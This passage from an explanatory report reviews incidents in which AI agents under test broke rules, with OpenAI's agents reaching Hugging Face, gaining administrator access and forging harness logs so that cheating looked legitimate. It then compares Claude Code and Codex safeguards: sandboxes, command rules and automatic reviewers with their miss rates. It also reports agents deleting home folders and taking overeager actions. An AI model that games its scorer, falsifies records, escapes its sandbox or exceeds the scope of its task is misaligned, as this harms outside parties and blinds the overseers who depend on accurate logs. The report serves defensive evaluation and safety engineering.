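The ratio doesn't show that impossibility alone changed the agents' behaviour. An agent that solves its task can stop, but one that can't solve it may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it much more time to find the board. OpenAI's other main finding fits this explanation. Participation in the board rose with reasoning effort, the setting that limits how much an agent may reason. Some agents had budgets far beyond those available in OpenAI's public products.

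If an agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, the chance that it has found the board is about 10% after 10 hours and 39% after 50. Working longer can therefore raise participation even if the agent does not become more willing to break rules.

Training probably also made the agents more willing to act outside the scope. In one case, an agent had to set the time of a post on a practice social network to a particular value, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator access and used it to change the time. The training system rewarded this as a success. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds exploration became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

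Preventing every such case is hard because training involves huge numbers of tasks, and some will always be faulty. A faulty task does the most damage when the model can earn a reward only by doing something the designer didn't intend. A persistent model will eventually find an unintended solution if one exists, and training then makes it more likely to look for one next time.

### Solutions or scoring rules?

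OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material for it, and on 8 July they began asking each other for that material. On this account, the break-in was an attempt to find or steal the answers.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to work out the flag for any task, within four hours according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). But they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw. They were trying to find records of other runs at Hugging Face that would show how this check worked, so that they could get past it.

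The investigators' account explains more of what happened. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a collection of genuine solutions would have been little use to them. The investigators' account also explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face when they already had the flags. But the two accounts overlap, since both describe agents trying to pass a test without doing the task, and the hundreds of agents may not all have had the same motive.

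Both sources have limitations. OpenAI was explaining its own failure. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also used about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI, and OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report.

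The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that, as far as the investigators know, did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out. They assumed there was a check because the research paper described one, but they had no evidence that OpenAI followed the paper on this point.

The motive affects which remedies would work. Keeping solutions off the internet would help if agents were looking for solutions, but not if they were trying to fool a scorer. Letting an agent report without penalty that a task is impossible could help in both cases. This worked in Anthropic's replays, but nobody appears to have tried it with the OpenAI agents.

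### Records that the agents changed

Checking an agent's claims against the harness's log works only if the agent can't alter the log. Some of OpenAI's agents developed ways to make the log show one command while a different one ran, so that their cheating would look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests, but they can't rule out that they missed others, because a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect.

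OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, because the false entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The company's monitors may use a different record, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators explain the discrepancy.

The harness should record commands and results somewhere the agent can't write to, even if the agent takes control of its own machine. A separate record of network traffic would also make false entries easier to spot.

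The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, perhaps because they assumed the scorer wouldn't read it. A monitor that reads the reasoning therefore had a good chance of catching them. Such a monitor did much worse with Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests.

### Where the two incidents differ

| | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Blocked, but reachable through a shared service |
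| Problem with the tasks | Some prompts wrongly implied that no solution lay within the scope | No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks |
| Communication between agents | Agents left accounts and instructions for others to reuse | About 1,200 agents used a message board |
| From first relevant security alert to final shutdown | Within an hour | About three weeks, with a short pause in early July |
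| Result | Attempted attacks on real people, with no harm found | A break-in at Hugging Face |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that in these and similar incidents, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." This fits AISI, which had no monitor watching its test live, better than it fits OpenAI. OpenAI should have been watching its agents more closely, but its security tools raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and people decided to let the test continue.

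Experts also disagree about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the magazine, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and warned that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised. He says companies still can't prevent this, despite strong commercial reasons to do so.

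There is good evidence for both views. The agents could not have reached anyone without the open connection at AISI or the vulnerable service at OpenAI. But in the 100 simulated scenarios, where models faced the same kinds of task, they tried to deliver malicious code in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. The setting alone can't explain a difference that large, even if some of the better-behaved models guessed they were in a test.

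### Remedies and the evidence for them

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had changed its internet access, live monitoring and test design, as promised, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has removed the shared service from the part of its research environment where the agents ran, and is changing its network, monitoring, training and incident response.

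| Remedy | What the organisations are doing | Evidence in the incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks | AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route. | No test |
| Justified internet access | AISI requires a reason for each grant of access. OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from direct or indirect access, apart from a cached service for specific needs. | No test |
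| Independent network layers | OpenAI limits connections at the sandbox and again around the wider group of machines. | OpenAI has begun testing its defences but gives no results |
| Live monitoring | AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions outside the scope. OpenAI is extending monitoring of reasoning and actions to training and tests. | OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in |
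| Fast shutdown | OpenAI is building tools to stop runs by type of agent, test or task. | AISI ended all its runs within an hour during the incident |
| Clear duties | OpenAI's staff are expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. | No test |

Anthropic confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. This is the simplest of the changes and would have prevented the attacks on real people, but only if there had been no other route to the internet. OpenAI's agents started without direct access and found another route, which is the argument for using several independent barriers. If an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each of two barriers, and the barriers fail independently, it has a 0.25% chance of getting past both. If both depend on the same vulnerable service, the chance is still close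 to 5%.

The monitoring result is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so its monitor had an advantage that it won't have on a new one. The report also doesn't give the number of false alarms the monitor produces. Too many would make staff less likely to stop a run when an alarm is real.

For the same reason, the rule on alerts may matter as much as the monitor. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test if the system had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

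OpenAI has also tested clearer limits. In preliminary experiments, it compared its usual research set-up with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) that its customers use, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. With the customer set-up, the model's tendency to break into out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym was less than 1% of its level with the research set-up. Because the harness and prompt changed together, the experiments don't show which of them made the difference. In another retrospective test, a second model that reviews commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

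These are large improvements, but they depend partly on the model following instructions, and Mythos 5 sometimes ignored an explicit ban. The Australian government's November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

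The Australian guidance also advises evaluators to test their emergency shutdown before they need it. In a useful drill, they would send a simulated serious alert to whoever is on call and time how long it takes to stop every agent. The drill should cover shared services as well as sandboxes, because agents may have left instructions, accounts or running programs in those services. In OpenAI's case, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

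## Claude Code and Codex: limits on the commands an agent may run

Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are coding agents that read and edit the files in a project and run commands, often on a computer that holds the user's important files. Both companies therefore use several layers of checks to limit what the model can do on the computer.

A model can issue a harmful command by mistake, or because it follows instructions that someone has planted in the material it reads.

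### A mistake that deleted home folders

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the model tried to make `$HOME`, which usually stands for the user's home folder, stand for a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. On most systems, the home folder holds most of the user's documents.

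A mistake like this is hard to spot because the command looks the same whether `$HOME` has its new value or its original one. If the new value applied to only one command, for example, the next command to use `$HOME` would again refer to the user's own files. The deletions happened mostly when users had given Codex full access, which switches off its sandbox, and had not turned on automatic review.

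Other mistakes come from doing more than the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this behaviour "overeager" and describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

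Prompt injection is an especially serious problem for security agents because much of what they read comes from attackers. In the OpenSec tests, the most effective injections influenced older models in up to a quarter of cases. Defenders can also use prompt injection. Mantis, a research system from 2024, placed injections in decoy services to disrupt attacking agents.

Newer coding agents can do much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. In two of the four set-ups, a second model checked risky actions before they ran, a feature called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

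| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode, three recent Claude models | 0% |
| Claude Code with permission checks off, recent Claude models | 0.09% |
| Codex with Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

Almost no attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without a second check, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. In Codex, attacks succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review than with full access. Auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference.

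Anthropic commissioned this comparison with a competitor. The test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 720 runs were ten repeats of only 72 scenarios, so a score of zero doesn't mean that auto mode stops every injection.

### Deleting a build folder

A build folder holds files that a project's tools generate from its source code. Programmers often delete it because the tools can generate it again. The usual command is `rm -rf build`, which removes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

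Suppose that an agent proposes this command while repairing a project, and that a colleague has saved the only copy of a dataset in the folder. Six layers could affect what happens:

| Layer | What it can take into account | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user's wishes, in ordinary language | The model may not follow them |
| Command rules | The text of the command | The folder's contents, or the same action written differently |
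| Human approval | The command and what the user knows about the project | Anything the user overlooks |
| Automatic review | The command and parts of the conversation | Evidence that the reviewer doesn't receive |
| File and network limits | The files and addresses that the command tries to reach | Whether the user wants the action |
| Logs | What the agent did | They can't undo it |

**Instructions.** A Claude Code project can have an instructions file, CLAUDE.md, which might tell the agent to ask before deleting any data. According to Anthropic, such instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. In auto mode, the reviewing model also reads the file, so an instruction there can influence both models. The reviewer also considers limits that the user states in conversation, but these limits can be lost when the harness shortens a long history. For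 a firm limit, Anthropic recommends a command rule.

**Command rules.** Claude Code first checks the rules that forbid a command, then those that require it to ask the user, then those that allow the command, and it applies the first rule that matches. A rule against every `rm` command would therefore stop the agent from using `rm` to delete the build folder, even if another rule allowed it. But a rule matches the text of a command, so it can miss other commands that delete the same folder. Anthropic says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

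Claude Code also has a check for the most damaging deletions, such as removing the home folder or the whole project. No allow rule can approve a deletion that this check recognises. The check covers some mistakes with variables, the named values that commands can use. For example, if the agent asks to delete everything inside `$BUILD_DIR` and that variable is empty, the command could start deleting from the top of the disk. In auto mode, Claude Code in the terminal normally asks the user about such a command and refuses it if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Anthropic says this lets an unattended session keep working.

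The command `rm -rf build` names one ordinary folder, so the special check lets it continue.

**Human approval.** In Claude Code's manual mode, the user sees the command and decides whether to allow it. This is the layer most likely to save the dataset, because the user may remember that it is there. With its usual settings, Codex doesn't ask for approval, because the folder is inside the project.

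**Automatic review.** In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the command. When Claude Code makes the review request itself, it sends the user's messages, the agent's earlier actions and the standing instructions, but not command output or the agent's explanations. Text planted in a file therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't argue for its plan.

The drawback is that the reviewer may lack useful evidence. Even if the agent has listed the folder's contents and the dataset is in the list, the reviewer doesn't receive the list. Claude Code partly makes up for this by giving the reviewer the result of a check for changes not yet recorded in git, the program that keeps the project's history. But programmers usually set git to ignore build folders, so the check would probably miss the dataset.

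The default policy allows ordinary file operations inside the project but blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The reviewer has to decide which rule applies to deleting the build folder. If the user clearly asked for the deletion, the reviewer would probably allow it, even if the folder contained a dataset.

Codex's reviewer never receives this command, because it examines only actions that need permission to cross the sandbox boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. If the agent asked to delete a folder elsewhere on the computer, the reviewer would receive the relevant command output and the agent's visible messages. It could also look at files itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This gives it more evidence than Claude Code's reviewer has, but also exposes it to more planted text.

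**File and network limits.** By default, Codex can write only inside the project and temporary folders, and its commands have no network access. The operating system enforces these limits. They would stop the agent from deleting the user's home folder, but not from deleting the dataset with `rm -rf build`. Codex also makes the folder with the project's git history read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the agent deleted source code by mistake, the user could recover every version saved in git.

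Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode. The sandbox covers terminal commands and any programs they start, but not the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, so the command rules have to cover those. The University of Vermont's advice on Claude Code warns that a control on one of these routes doesn't automatically cover the other.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out private login keys. Without file limits, it could change files to help it escape the sandbox. Even with both, an agent can send data to any address it is allowed to contact. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures through permitted routes like this one led Anthropic to revise its designs.

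**Logs.** Codex can export records of approval decisions and command results to a company, but this is off by default. Claude Code keeps a list of the actions its reviewer refused. If an agent deleted a dataset, a good log would show who or what allowed the deletion, but restoring the data would require a backup.

### Fewer questions for the user

With a sandbox, the harness no longer has to ask permission for actions that can't do much damage. Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests.

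Automatic review spares the user most of the remaining approval requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe typical use of Codex inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and refuses 7. After four of those refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who would have had to answer all 720 requests under manual approval.

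In this example, the sandbox handles 93% of the actions without a model having to judge them. It also makes running `rm -rf build` without review tolerable, because the command can't damage anything outside the project.

### Do people notice dangerous commands?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Perhaps people find a whole plan easier to judge than the hundredth command of the day.

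Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid professional testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

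The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless.

Approving an agent's commands out of habit can lead to data loss. Develeap describes a developer who asked Claude to tidy the packages in an old project and approved the clean-up command it suggested. The command ended with a reference to the home folder, and the developer lost documents, downloads and stored passwords.

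The study offers rough evidence that having a person check whatever auto mode lets through would help only slightly. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding their refusals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two kinds of review had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better, but the study didn't test that.

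Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### Misses and false alarms

The published miss rates for automatic review vary enormously:

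| Test | Product and reviewing model | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | Claude Code, 2026 version | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research | Claude Code, after improvements | 7% |
| Artificial overeager actions | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |
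| Artificial prompt injections | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.7% |
| 128 clean-up and maintenance scenarios | Claude Code, auto mode with Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |

The figure for prompt injections in Codex covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. If destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the reviewer missed 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because the harm wasn't serious enough to justify blocking them, and that researchers often agreed.

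The first row is the most useful for judging everyday mistakes because its actions came from real sessions. But 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to catch as well.

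The last row comes from a stress test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The scenarios included cancelling jobs and deleting generated files, and the test varied how precisely the user's request named the target and how much damage the agent could do. Claude Code's earlier steps let 93 of the agent's 253 actions through without sending them to the reviewing model. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and the result depends heavily on what counted as going too far. The 81% figure is not the miss rate for normal work, but the test suggests that auto mode works badly when requests are vague.

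A stricter reviewer would miss less but interrupt more often. Anthropic published figures for both settings because its reviewer works in two stages. The first is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. The second is slower and reasons about whatever the first flagged.

| | Real overeager actions missed | Blocked actions per 10,000 harmless ones |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 850 |
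| Both stages | 17% | 40 |

Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses in exchange for about one-twentieth as many false alarms. That tradeoff is probably right for most programmers, who would switch off a tool that stopped them 850 times, but it isn't obviously right for an agent with access to a company's main database.

### Three harmful commands

Suppose that an agent issues three harmful commands in one session and that the reviewer misses each one with probability m. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one command gets through is

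1 − (1 − m)³

With m = 0.17, this gives 1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43. With the 7% miss rate from Apollo's attacks, it is still about 0.20. A reviewer that catches most harmful commands can therefore fail fairly often over a long session.

However, the misses are unlikely to be independent. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, the reviewer might take the request "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of changes to a project) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Because the request stays in the conversation, a reviewer that misreads it once may well misread it again at the next command.

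In the extreme case, the reviewer either misses all three commands or catches all three. The chance that any get through is then 17% instead of 43%, but if one gets through, all three do. On average, about half a harmful command gets through per session in both cases, but shared causes concentrate the damage in fewer sessions than independent misses do.

After a refusal, the agent may try the same thing in another form. Both products tell it not to work around refusals. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

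### What the reviewer might have done in July

In the experiments that OpenAI ran after the attack on Hugging Face, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and the customer harness and system prompt made break-ins to outside systems far rarer. (OpenAI had left all three out of the original test.)

Stopping "most" dangerous actions sounds like weak protection against an attack on another company, but the limit on refusals could make it stronger. An agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions would probably reach three refusals in a row, and Codex would then interrupt it. The agent could still do harm before that happens.

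The reviewer might not have received every important action. In normal use, Auto-review examines only requests to cross a boundary, and the July agents got out through a package service that they had permission to contact. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do harm inside the sandbox. They therefore recommend monitoring the model's reasoning separately.

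### The cost to legitimate security work

Many actions that a coding agent should avoid are normal in an authorised penetration test. By default, Claude Code's reviewer blocks scans of neighbouring machines, tunnels that open a local service to the internet, and port-forwards that relay network traffic into sensitive systems. It allows the agent to read and write security code, so it is less likely to block work such as patching.

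Users can describe their environment in the settings, including which systems they trust and what the agent may reach. They can also approve a particular action in conversation, but they have to name it. In Anthropic's example, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite shared history, but directly asking it to overwrite that history does. Penetration testers should find it easier than most people to specify what the agent may do, because they already need a written scope.

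The reviewing model has to interpret that description and can get it wrong, so network limits are a better way to enforce the scope. In Codex, a tester could allow only the addresses of the authorised targets. Blocked addresses always take priority over allowed ones, and commands can't reach machines on a private network unless the tester lists them or opens local access. But if the tester turns on network access without the separate feature that applies the list, commands can contact any address on the internet.

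Limits that get in the way too often may make people less safe by frustrating them into switching protections off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which allows nearly everything, because a Python program can do almost anything. Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode. Most of the users whose home folders were deleted had switched off the protections that could have saved their files.

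### How the layers compare with official guidance

The Australian government's guidance on AI test environments warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, and that warning applies to Claude Code and Codex too. An instruction in CLAUDE.md is a prompt, so it should be backed by command rules, file limits and network limits, which work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

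Automatic review falls between the two. It is separate from the agent, and the harness enforces its decisions, but another language model makes them. Both companies say it guarantees nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible but hard to do well, given how few dangerous commands its testers noticed.

The limits on refusals stop an agent automatically, but only after the reviewer has recognised several bad actions. An agent whose harmful commands all look acceptable never reaches those limits, so someone also needs a way to stop it from outside. The guidance advises testing that method in advance.
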